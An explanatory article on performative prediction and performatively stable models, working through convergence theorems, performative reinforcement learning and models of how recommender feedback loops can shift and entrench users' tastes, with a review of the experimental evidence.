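# Performatively stable equilibria that entrench the user shifts a retrained system caused

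## What is a performatively stable system?

A machine-learning model is *performatively stable* when it is the best available fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on fresh data therefore produces the same model. The concept comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language. A performative utterance, such as "I promise", carries out an act instead of describing one, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field.

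A video service might fit a new recommender every week to the previous week's clicks. Users click on what they like among the videos they see, which last week's recommender chose. That recommender may also have changed what they like. Someone who watched three cooking videos because they were at the top of the screen may now look for a fourth. The click log doesn't distinguish this new interest from an old one, so the next recommender treats both the same way and ranks cooking higher still. After some weeks, retraining may produce a recommender identical to the previous one. The engineers then have a model that no longer changes and whose predictions come true, so they might naturally conclude that it has learned its users' tastes.

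Real services retrain at least this often. According to *DRanker* (2026), Disney+ frequently retrains its homepage ranking model during the week, using several months of viewers' engagement history. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a test in which the streaming service Tubi retrained a ranking model daily on recent interactions to keep up with shifts in behaviour. A log of interactions does not show which of those shifts the ranking model caused.

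*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem behind performative stability to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economic activity it was about and so defeat itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Suppose that publishing the forecast ŷ leads to the outcome R(ŷ), with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph meets the diagonal at some point, where ŷ = R(ŷ) and the published forecast comes true. A point that a function maps to itself is called a *fixed point*, and performative stability applies the same idea to a whole model.

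### The definitions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) set up the framework that nearly all later work uses. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The framework's main device, the *distribution map* D, assigns to each θ the distribution of data, D(θ), that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. This assumption is false for the video service, because a different recommender would have led to different viewing histories and clicks.

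The basic map is stateless, meaning that the data depend only on the current model. The same model yields the same data whether it is deployed in March or in October. If people's behaviour also depends on the models they encountered earlier, the response is *stateful*, and the framework needs an extension.

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly model θ does on a data point z. Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on data from the distribution D. Then:

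- *Repeated retraining* produces a sequence of models in which θₜ₊₁ is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).
- The *performative risk* of a model is PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ.
- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ.

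To be stable, θₛ must perform at least as well as every other candidate model on the data that deploying θₛ produces. The condition for optimality instead evaluates each candidate on the data that its own deployment would produce. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference using game theory. A stable point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where the model is a best response to the population's current behavior. An optimal point corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the deployer commits first and takes the population's reaction into account. Repeated retraining is what a *myopic learner* does, meaning one that optimizes the current result without considering how its outputs change later data.

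A company can check from its own logs whether its model is stable. In the test Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the company collects data under the current model, finds the model that best fits those data, and checks whether the current model does at least as well. It can't check for optimality this way, because logs gathered under one model don't show how people would have behaved under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

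### A biased coin

An example from Perdomo and colleagues can be worked by hand. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and an outcome Y, equal to 1 or 0. The model predicts that Y = 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ measures the feature's own effect on the outcome and ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. For the video service, X = +1 could mean that a user leans mildly toward cooking videos, and Y = 1 could mean that the user clicks on one.

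Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A model with θ = 0 predicts 0.5 for everyone and has no performative effect, so users with X = +1 click at a rate of 0.70. Retraining with squared error loss sets the prediction to the click rate in the latest data, so θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ.

| Deployed θ | Predicted click rate, X = +1 | Resulting click rate, X = +1 | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.2500 |
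| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

Retraining raises θ and the click rate for users with X = 1 in shrinking steps until θ settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The model then correctly predicts a click rate of 0.75 for these users, but its deployment has raised that rate from 0.70. This rise is an *induced shift*, a change in users' behaviour that the deployed system caused. For users with X = −1, the rate falls from 0.30 to 0.25, widening the gap between the two groups from 0.40 to 0.50. An analyst with data only from the stable model would find perfect calibration and no trace of the earlier rates. This is the simplest form of *entrenchment*, in which a shift persists because the data it produces confirm the model that caused it. Because the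 coin is memoryless, switching back to θ = 0 would immediately return the rate for users with X = 1 to 0.70. The rate in a stateful population might not return immediately.

The optimal model, at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, predicts a click rate of 0.833, but the actual rate is 0.767. It still has a lower performative risk than the stable model because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict than even ones, and the optimal model makes outcomes more lopsided. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the population as it is, and *steering* means improving the score by changing the population. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on present data by 0.0069 but reduces it by 0.0111 by changing what people do. Repeated retraining ignores the second effect, though it still moved the click rate by five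 points as a by-product.

The stable model is close to optimal in this case. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in other cases it can be the worst model available by the same measure.

### When retraining converges

Whether retraining comes to rest depends on how strongly the data react to the model and on the shape of the loss. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, in the slightly simpler form that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give it, has three conditions:

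- The loss is γ-strongly convex in θ. Its graph curves upward at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so that the best fit is a single, well-marked point.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data. Moving a data point by some distance changes the gradient of the loss, its slope with respect to θ, by at most β times that distance.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, with ε < γ/β. The distance between D(θ) and D(φ) is at most ε times the distance between the models θ and φ. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

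Under these conditions there is exactly one stable point, θₛ, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model. After k rounds, the model's distance to θₛ is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance.

The proof compares what retraining does to two different models. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after the deployment of θ. By sensitivity, the data from θ and from φ lie at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. By smoothness, the average gradient at any given point therefore differs between the two data sets by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Now look at the point G(φ). It is the best fit to the data from φ, so the gradient there on those data is zero (leaving aside the edge of the parameter space), and on the data from θ it is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖. Strong convexity supplies a bound in the other direction: on the data from θ, the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to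 the best fit G(θ). Put together, the bounds give

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. This makes retraining a *contraction*, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, which repeated retraining approaches from any starting model. In the coin example β = γ = 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, and the distance to the stable point shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

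When the theorem applies, the stable point is unique, so the first model doesn't affect where retraining ends up. A company that began with a badly biased recommender reaches the same point as one that began with a careful recommender. This point can still entrench a shift, because it differs from the users' state before any recommender arrived. In the coin example, every start leads to 0.75 rather than the original 0.70.

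Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions doesn't hold. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by even a small margin, computing an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete in general. That makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, so an efficient algorithm of any kind, not just retraining, is unlikely to exist. The problem remains this hard even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

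Randomizing over models avoids this problem. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that stability can be reached without any assumption about how people respond. Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the single model that looks best in hindsight on the data collected. For each prediction, the system picks uniformly at random from all the models that such an algorithm deployed. This mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generated. This is a weaker kind of stability than the coin's, because only the mixture as a whole is stable and the individual models may keep changing from one deployment to the next.

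### From predictions to policies

A recommender that plans ahead picks a sequence of videos to increase total viewing over weeks, not just to get single clicks. Reinforcement learning describes this task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states (such as what a user has recently watched), actions (what to show next), a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest total reward, where a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

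In ordinary reinforcement learning, actions already change the user's state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) also lets the rules of the process depend on the policy. Deploying the policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own rewards and transition probabilities. For example, going from one cooking video to another is an ordinary transition, and a performative change occurs when living under a certain policy makes people more likely to make that transition.

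The definitions carry over with reward in place of loss. Let V(π, M) be the total discounted reward of policy π in environment M. A policy πₛ is performatively stable if it maximizes V(π, M(πₛ)) over all π, and performatively optimal if it maximizes V(π, M(π)). The two can differ even in an environment with a single state. Suppose the learner has two actions, a and b, and chooses a with probability θ. The reward for a is ½ − εθ and the reward for b is ½ + εθ, so playing a makes b more rewarding. Whenever θ is above zero, b looks better in the data, and a retrained learner stops playing a. At θ = 0 both actions earn ½, so the learner has no reason to change and always playing b is stable. But a policy with θ = ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 per step. The stable learner doesn't observe this advantage because b earns more than a only when the learner sometimes plays a.

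Mandal et al. prove a convergence theorem for this setting as well. It is stated in terms of *occupancy measures*, tables that record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The theorem has two conditions. First, when the occupancy measure d changes, rewards and transition probabilities may change by at most εᵣ and εₚ times as much. Second, the learner must be strongly regularized, by subtracting a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² from its total reward. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits out, and it has the same role as strong convexity in prediction. It is needed because total reward is linear in d, so without it a tiny change in the environment can switch the best policy to a very different one. The penalty is strong enough if λ exceeds 12·S^(3/2)·(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴, where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. Repeated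 optimization then converges, again at a geometric rate, to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective.

With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed roughly two million, while total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if single rewards lie between 0 and 1. A regularization penalty that large outweighs the reward the learner was supposed to maximize. Mandal and colleagues show that for a suitable λ the result is still approximately stable for the original reward, with an error that vanishes as the environment becomes less responsive. In their simulations, a much smaller λ was sometimes enough. In a grid world where one learning agent guides a figure toward a goal and other agents can overrule its moves, repeated optimization settled with λ = 1 when the others reacted smoothly enough, but not when they reacted sharply. *Performative Reinforcement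 Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) later extended the theorem to environments with very many states, provided that a limited number of features describes them.

Randomizing over policies helps less than it does in prediction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a mixture of policies can reach a local form of stability in any environment. Local stability weighs possible changes to the policy by the states that the deployed policies visit. Full stability, against any alternative policy, is not always possible. Mandal constructs an environment where a mixture is perfectly locally stable, but every mixture falls short of full stability by a fixed margin. A policy that rarely leads users to some part of the catalogue can therefore look unimprovable on its own traffic even when a quite different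 policy would earn more from the same users.

### Unchanged is not the same as attracting

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged, but it may not return to that model after a small disturbance. A fixed point to which retraining does return is called *attracting*, which is what people often mean by "stable." Under the conditions of the convergence theorem, retraining is a contraction, so it converges to the one stable point from every starting model. Outside those conditions, whether a stable point is attracting depends on how retraining behaves near it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) states the usual test, that retraining converges from nearby starts if the spectral radius of the retraining map's Jacobian at the fixed point is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which small deviations grow in the long run.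 For a model with a single parameter, it is the steepness of the map's graph at that point.

An example in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) has both attracting and repelling stable points. The model is a single number x, a forecast of how often some event occurs, and the event then occurs at a rate p(x). The curve p starts flat at p(0) = 0, rises steeply and levels off at p(1) = 1. With squared error as the loss, retraining replaces x with p(x). The paper notes that 0 and 1 are both stable. Solving p(x) = x for its curve gives a third stable point near 0.227, where the slope is about 2.2. Retraining leaves a model at exactly that point unchanged, but a slight error in either direction more than doubles with each round. Starting from 0.20, the forecasts go to 0.17, 0.11, 0.02 and then toward 0. Starting from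 0.30, they go to 0.38, 0.54, 0.76, 0.94 and then toward 1. Perdomo and colleagues construct a system whose only stable point repels in this way.

Noise in the data makes it unlikely that a real system would stay at a repelling point for long, so a recommender that has stayed the same through many rounds of retraining is probably near an attracting one. Attracting points are also harder to correct, because the next few rounds of retraining undo any small change to the model. When there are several attracting points, the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that retraining reaches the same point from any starting model. Two services with the same users and training method could end up at opposite extremes, one with a click rate near 0 and the other near 1, because their first models differed by a tenth.

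## How can a recommender come to confirm a taste it created?

In the S-shaped forecasting example, the first model determined where retraining ended up because the event's rate reacted steeply to the forecast. A recommender's first model can matter simply because people often grow fonder of what they keep seeing. If a recommender starts with the wrong item and shows it for long enough, the user's taste may shift until the item is the right one. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of this process that is simple enough to work through by hand.

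### How a taste moves

The model represents a user's taste as a vector p, whose entries measure how strongly the user leans toward each attribute, such as a film's genre. Each item has a vector q over the same attributes. All the vectors have length 1, so only their directions matter. The user's *affinity* for an item is the inner product p·q, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It runs from −1 for the strongest dislike to 1 for a perfect match, and it stands for something a service can measure, such as a rating or watch time.

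When the recommender shows item qₜ at step t, the taste changes as follows:

p̃ = pₜ + η (pₜ·qₜ) qₜ, and then pₜ₊₁ = p̃ / ‖p̃‖.

The first part adds some of the item's vector to the taste, in proportion to the affinity. The second part rescales the result to length 1. The positive step size η sets how impressionable the user is. A user who likes the item (positive affinity) moves toward it, and a user who dislikes it (negative affinity) moves away. Dean and Morgenstern took this rule, known as biased assimilation, from a 2019 model of how opinions polarize.

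Suppose the recommender shows the same item q at every step. We can split the taste into a part that points along q and a part at right angles to it. Each showing multiplies the part along q by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone, and the rescaling then changes both by the same factor. The ratio of the second part to the first is the tangent of the angle between taste and item, so this tangent shrinks by a factor of 1 + η with every showing. Proposition 1 of the paper expresses the same fact in terms of affinity:

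(pₜ·q)⁻² − 1 = (1 + η)⁻²ᵗ [(p₀·q)⁻² − 1].

The left side is the squared tangent. (The proposition as printed has −t in the exponent, but its proof gives −2t.) The right side goes to zero as t grows, so the affinity approaches 1 if it began positive and −1 if it began negative. Even a user who started with only a slight liking for the item develops a taste that, in the limit, matches it exactly.

It doesn't help much if people become less impressionable with age or experience. Dean and Morgenstern also analyse a step size that declines over time. If it is 1/(t + 1), the tangent after t showings falls to 1/(t + 1) of its original value. The taste shifts more slowly than before but ends up in the same place.

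### The wrong item becomes the right one

Suppose video A is about cooking, video B is about football, and their vectors are at right angles. A new user has an affinity of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and η is 0.1. B is the better recommendation, but the first model has little data on this user and recommends A. Each showing of A multiplies the ratio of the user's affinity for A to their affinity for B by 1.1.

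| Showings of A | Affinity for A | Affinity for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

After three showings the affinities are almost equal, and the fourth puts A ahead. If the service then measures both affinities accurately and retrains, it will correctly find that A is the best recommendation for the user as they are at that point. From the seventh showing on, engagement with A is higher than engagement with B would have been at the start. After twenty showings it has risen by almost two thirds, and the induced shift is entrenched.

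This happens only if the error goes uncorrected for four showings. If the service had measured both affinities after two showings, it would have found 0.67 for A and 0.74 for B and switched to B. Showing B would then have shifted the user's taste toward B. For a service that always shows the current favourite, the point of equal affinities works like the repelling stable point in the forecasting example.

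Such an error could last because, as Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows that category, and so collects few clicks that could correct the estimate. If changing the policy is costly, or only happens once the evidence passes some threshold, the recommender can stay in what they call an "inaction zone". In the two-video example, a service that shows only A gets no new data about B, so its mistake could easily last longer than four showings.

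The company has little incentive to look for the mistake either. Had it shown B from the start, the affinity for B would have reached 0.99 after twenty showings. Over those twenty showings, the affinities add up to 18.7 for B and 16.9 for A. The gap hardly grows after that and never reaches 2, however many videos the user watches. Dean and Morgenstern measure a policy by its *regret*, its total shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1 at every step. They prove more generally that repeating any item the user initially likes keeps regret below a constant.

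They also show that a recommender can score well after learning very little about a user. Their explore-then-commit algorithm starts with two items, one the user likes and one the user dislikes, without information about which is which. It picks one at random, shows it repeatedly for a trial period, and adds up the noisy ratings. If the sum is positive, it keeps showing that item forever. Otherwise it switches to the other. The trial has to last about σ² log(T)/a² steps, where σ measures the noise in the ratings, T is the total number of steps, and a is the smallest of three quantities: the strength of the user's feeling about each of the two items, and the strength of the opposition between them. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.6 and T = 10,000, seven trial showings are enough. After that, the recommender gets close to perfect ratings, having learned only whether the user liked or disliked one item.

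### Many self-confirming recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern's result implies that any item the user likes even slightly can become a self-confirming recommendation, though they don't discuss it in terms of performative stability. If the service shows the item for long enough, the user's affinity for it approaches 1, and no other item can beat that. A catalogue with a thousand mildly likeable items therefore offers about a thousand different stable outcomes for a single user, and early errors help determine which one occurs. A weak starting affinity only makes the process take longer. If the user's affinity for A had been 0.05 instead of 0.6, with nearly all of the taste pointing at B, A would have needed 32 showings to overtake B.

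The recommender can't, however, create a liking from nothing. Under the update rule, an affinity of exactly zero stays at zero, and a disliked item only becomes more disliked, so retraining soon drops it. The recommender creates a new ranking by turning a second choice into a first.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath remove even this limit in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024). In their model, tastes drift toward whatever the recommender shows, whether or not the user likes it. Their recommender is a *bandit*, an algorithm that learns from the feedback on each recommendation and must balance trying items out against using what it has learned. It shows each item with a probability proportional to exp(a × estimated affinity), so it picks almost at random when a is near zero and nearly always picks the item with the highest estimated affinity when a is large.

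When users' tastes are fixed, Lankireddy and colleagues find a single equilibrium, where the estimates match the true tastes. When tastes drift, they find that recommenders which exploit more can polarize them. A small case worked out from their equations shows how this comes about. With two items at right angles, the share x of showings that go to item A in equilibrium has to satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(2x − 1))).

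If a is 2 or less, the only solution is x = ½. At a = 3 there are three solutions. The even split is now unstable, and the process moves toward a share of either 0.93 or 0.07. This recommender isn't especially greedy, since at a = 3 an item whose estimated affinity is 0.1 higher than its rival's is only about 1.35 times as likely to appear. Users with no initial preference between the items could end up seeing one of them 93% of the time because of a few chance recommendations early on.

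Both of these recommenders are myopic, so neither plans to change anybody's taste. Planning does seem to make the shifts larger. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a group of users under different recommenders. One trained by reinforcement learning drove the users' preferences to a single spot, and a myopic one pushed them toward the same spot less strongly. Under random recommendations, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way.

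### Why the convergence theorem does not rule this out

This example is consistent with the convergence theorem of the previous section, which guarantees exactly one stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model, because the theorem assumes a stateless response and this user's response is stateful. The same policy, "always show A", yields an affinity of 0.6 on the first day and 0.98 after twenty showings. The step size of 0.1 looks weak, but the small effects add up because nothing in Dean and Morgenstern's model moves the taste back toward where it started.

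For the first model to affect the final outcome, either people must respond strongly to the current model, as in the S-shaped example, or their responses must depend on their history. Dependence on history isn't always enough. Users in Lankireddy and colleagues' setup are affected by their history, but the two-item case still has only one equilibrium when a is below 2.

Forgetting also affects the outcome. Suppose that in the two-video example, the ratio of the affinities moves part of the way back to its original value of 0.75 between showings. If it moves halfway back each time, it settles at 0.83. B remains the favourite, and an accurate retraining would correct the error even after a hundred showings of A. If it moves only a fifth of the way back, it settles at 1.25 and A becomes the favourite. So the importance of the first model depends on how quickly tastes recover compared with how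 often the recommender reinforces the shift, which can only be learned by studying people.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is boredom. Someone who has watched twenty cooking videos may be sick of them, and Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom produces a negative feedback loop, whereas their model has a positive one. In the two-video example, boredom would lower the measured affinity for A as the user keeps seeing it, and push the next retraining back toward B.

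*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal model of boredom. A user's attention span at each step is half of its previous value plus the quality of the last video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, both attention span and watch time settle at 2. If quality stays at 0.5, attention span falls to 1 and watch time to 0.5, so halving the quality cuts viewing to a quarter. This user is also stateful, but has a short memory, because each video's contribution to attention span halves at every step. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of it is left.

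Dean and colleagues also include a noise term for outside factors. Dean and Morgenstern's taste update has no such term, so nobody in their model takes up cooking because of a friend or watches football because the World Cup is on. Such influences could move a user across the line between A and B in either direction. The catalogue in their model is also fixed. On a real platform, creators notice what the recommender promotes and make more of it, which would probably strengthen the loop. However, Dean and colleagues observe that most research has modelled viewers and creators separately.

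The rescaling to length 1 is a less visible assumption, and it fixes the overall size of each user's affinities. The affinity for football falls from 0.80 to 0.19 only because the affinity for cooking has grown. Without the rescaling, football would have stayed at 0.80, although cooking would still have overtaken it at the fourth showing. The prediction that the ranking reverses is therefore more robust than the prediction that the old taste fades.

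### Do recommendations change what people like?

These models assume that exposure changes tastes, which is hard to establish for real people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that how much undesirable and manipulative influence recommenders exert on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

The best-known early experiments studied something narrower, the predicted rating that a recommender displays next to an item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three of them in the laboratory. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, some saw a made-up prediction that they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others saw one of 4.5. Those who saw the low prediction gave the episode 2.78 on average and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard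 deviations. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22. When the experimenters described the recommender as an early test version, the difference shrank to 0.25 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the experimenters raised or lowered a working recommender's predictions by 1.5 stars for some of the 197 participants. Ratings after an inflated prediction were about half a star higher than after a deflated one. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that were off by various amounts, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of error.

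The sitcom experiment suggests that these numbers changed what people reported more than what they enjoyed. Some participants saw the fake prediction only after the episode had finished, too late to affect their experience of watching, and it moved their ratings about as much as when others saw it earlier.

A recommender trains on the reports, though, so the loop could still operate. Suppose it overestimates a user's rating by 1.5 points, displays the prediction, and treats the rating it gets back as accurate. If we use the figure of 0.35 as a rough estimate of how much of the error carries over each time, its next errors will be about 0.53, 0.18, and 0.06 points. The error shrinks toward zero, in a contraction like the one in the convergence theorem. Anchoring on displayed ratings is probably too weak to entrench an error by itself, at least if users rate similar items again and the effect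 stays the same size.

Anchored ratings can still contaminate a recommender's inputs in the meantime and lower the quality of later recommendations, as *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in randomized laboratory tests that graphical displays produce less bias than numbers do, but no design they tried removed it.

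Repeated exposure is closer to what the preference models describe, and the evidence on it comes mostly from music. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, followed 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal for twelve weeks. The participants were not especially familiar with electronic music or fond of it. They were observed for four weeks, received a mix of electronic music every weekday for the next four, and then went four weeks without mixes. Each participant was randomly assigned to mixes with either high or low diversity. Questionnaires before, during and after tracked their attitudes.

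Porcaro and colleagues report that diverse recommendations made people more open to listening to the genre, and that exposure weakened both positive and negative associations with it. The second finding fits badly with biased assimilation, which predicts that exposure deepens a dislike. But everyone in the study received recommendations, so the random assignment isolates the effect of diversity, not of exposure itself.

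Liang and Willemsen looked at behaviour as well as attitudes. They gave people a tool for exploring a music genre of their choice, and over six weeks the users' top Spotify tracks moved somewhat closer to that genre. The models assume this kind of drift, but the users had picked the genre themselves, and some of them might have moved toward it anyway. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the content, but as *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* explains, forced exposure leaves out the users' own choices, which are half of the feedback loop.

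The newest and largest test left those choices in place. Luo and colleagues analysed a randomized experiment on a major short-video platform that wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged treated users to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week. The increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended, when the extra reminders were no longer there to cause it directly. Luo and colleagues trace it to the recommender, which had learned from responses to the campaign that these users would watch celebrity content and kept supplying more.

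This is good evidence for one half of the loop, in which a temporary change in what people see can alter the data, and through the data the policy, for much longer than the change lasts. It's less clear whether the users' tastes changed. Luo and colleagues think that users already wanted celebrity videos and that the campaign revealed a demand the old policy had missed. If so, the recommender corrected an error, whereas in the two-video example it entrenched one. The usage figures would look much the same in both cases, because users would see more of a category and engage with it more, and the policy would keep recommending it.

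A third possibility is that people's tastes stay the same while their knowledge of those tastes changes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) develops a theory in which consumers infer what they like from what they have consumed. In this theory, trying goods one at a time teaches them the most, and concentrated exposure to similar goods can sustain or even amplify a mistaken belief about their own tastes. A football fan who saw only cooking videos might never learn that they like football, and their clicks would again look like those of someone content with cooking videos.

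These explanations look similar in the data, which may be why *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes recent evidence on preference-reinforcing loops as mixed and inconclusive. They differ in what they predict for items the platform hasn't been showing. If the campaign only uncovered existing demand, treated users should like those items about as much as they did before, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model they should like them less. To tell which explanation is right, a platform would have to show the neglected items to both treated and untreated users and compare their responses.

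## Does retraining settle, or does it drive users to extremes?

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, affinity can't rise above 1, so each loop has a limit at which it can settle. Interest is unbounded in other models, and in some of them the loop never settles.

### Interest without a ceiling

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item as a number μ, which is large and positive when the user strongly likes the item and large and negative when they strongly dislike it. Each time the recommender shows the item, μ changes by an amount that depends on its current value and on chance. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if μ is certain to move beyond any given distance from its starting value, though it may come back. It is *strongly degenerate* if μ's distance from its starting value tends to infinity, so that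 μ eventually leaves any given range for good.

Jiang and colleagues first suppose that the user sees a single item over and over, to separate the user's part in this from the recommender's. Weak degeneracy then requires only a technical continuity condition and a threshold above which the user's interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that changes in interest have a maximum size and that, once interest is extreme enough, the average change makes it more extreme by at least some fixed amount.

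Weak degeneracy is such a mild condition that it covers users nobody would worry about. Suppose a user's interest halves at each showing, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is then added. The halving keeps pulling interest back toward zero, but the noise has no maximum, so interest will eventually exceed 10, though in fewer than one in 10¹⁷ showings. Only strong degeneracy describes a user who is driven to an extreme and stays there.

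Whether interest settles or goes to an extreme depends on how the user reacts. In a version of the model without chance, each showing changes interest μ by kμ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, interest reinforces itself and grows exponentially, unless it starts exactly at −b/k. The theorems therefore show what follows if interest reinforces itself, but they don't establish whether people's interests do so.

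### Why accuracy can make it worse

Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user and 100 items. The recommender showed the user five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in each item, μ, started between −1 and 1. The probability of a click was σ(μ) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at μ = 0 and 73% at μ = 1. Clicking an item added δ to the user's interest in it, and ignoring it subtracted δ, with δ drawn at random for each item from between −0.01 and 0.01.

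The paper states that interest in every item then goes to plus or minus infinity, but under these rules that is true only where δ is positive. Where δ is negative, as it is for about half of the items, clicks lower interest and ignored showings raise it, so interest drifts back toward zero, much as it would if users got bored.

The simulation compared five recommenders by how fast they moved the user's interests away from their starting values, averaged over 30 runs:

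| Recommender | Items it shows | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the highest δ | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes most, known without error | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates, each drawn at random from the values the data make plausible | Third |
| UCB | Those with the highest estimated click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | Fourth |
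| Random | Any five | Slowest |

The Oracle recommender predicts the user's interests perfectly and shows the items the user likes most, which is what most engineers are trying to build. It pushes the user's interests toward extremes quickly because the user is likely to click on the items it shows, and each click makes those items more likely to be shown again. A less accurate recommender would sometimes show items the user is less likely to click. Jiang and colleagues argue that once the fastest-growing items have reached the top of the user's list, always showing the top items leads to degeneracy fastest.

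Until then, the Oracle can keep recommending items that the user liked at the start but that gain interest slowly. Exploration can therefore speed up the drift. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's rankings, interest drifted faster than without noise, because the Oracle came across items that gained interest faster by chance. Among the noisy versions, though, more noise meant slower drift.

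Exploration only delays the drift to extremes in this model, since even random recommendations eventually push the user there. But in the bandit model of Lankireddy and colleagues, enough exploration leaves an even split as the only equilibrium. The two models assume different users. Lankireddy and colleagues' users drift toward the mix of items they see, so a balanced mix keeps them balanced, whereas Jiang and colleagues' user has a separate, self-reinforcing interest in each item.

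Adding new items can keep a recommender from driving users to extremes. A recommender that runs forever on a finite catalogue must show at least one item infinitely often, but if the catalogue keeps growing, it can drop each item before interest in it has gone far. When five new items arrived at every step, the random recommender and both bandits stopped driving interest toward extremes over 10,000 steps, but the Oracle and the Optimal Oracle did not.

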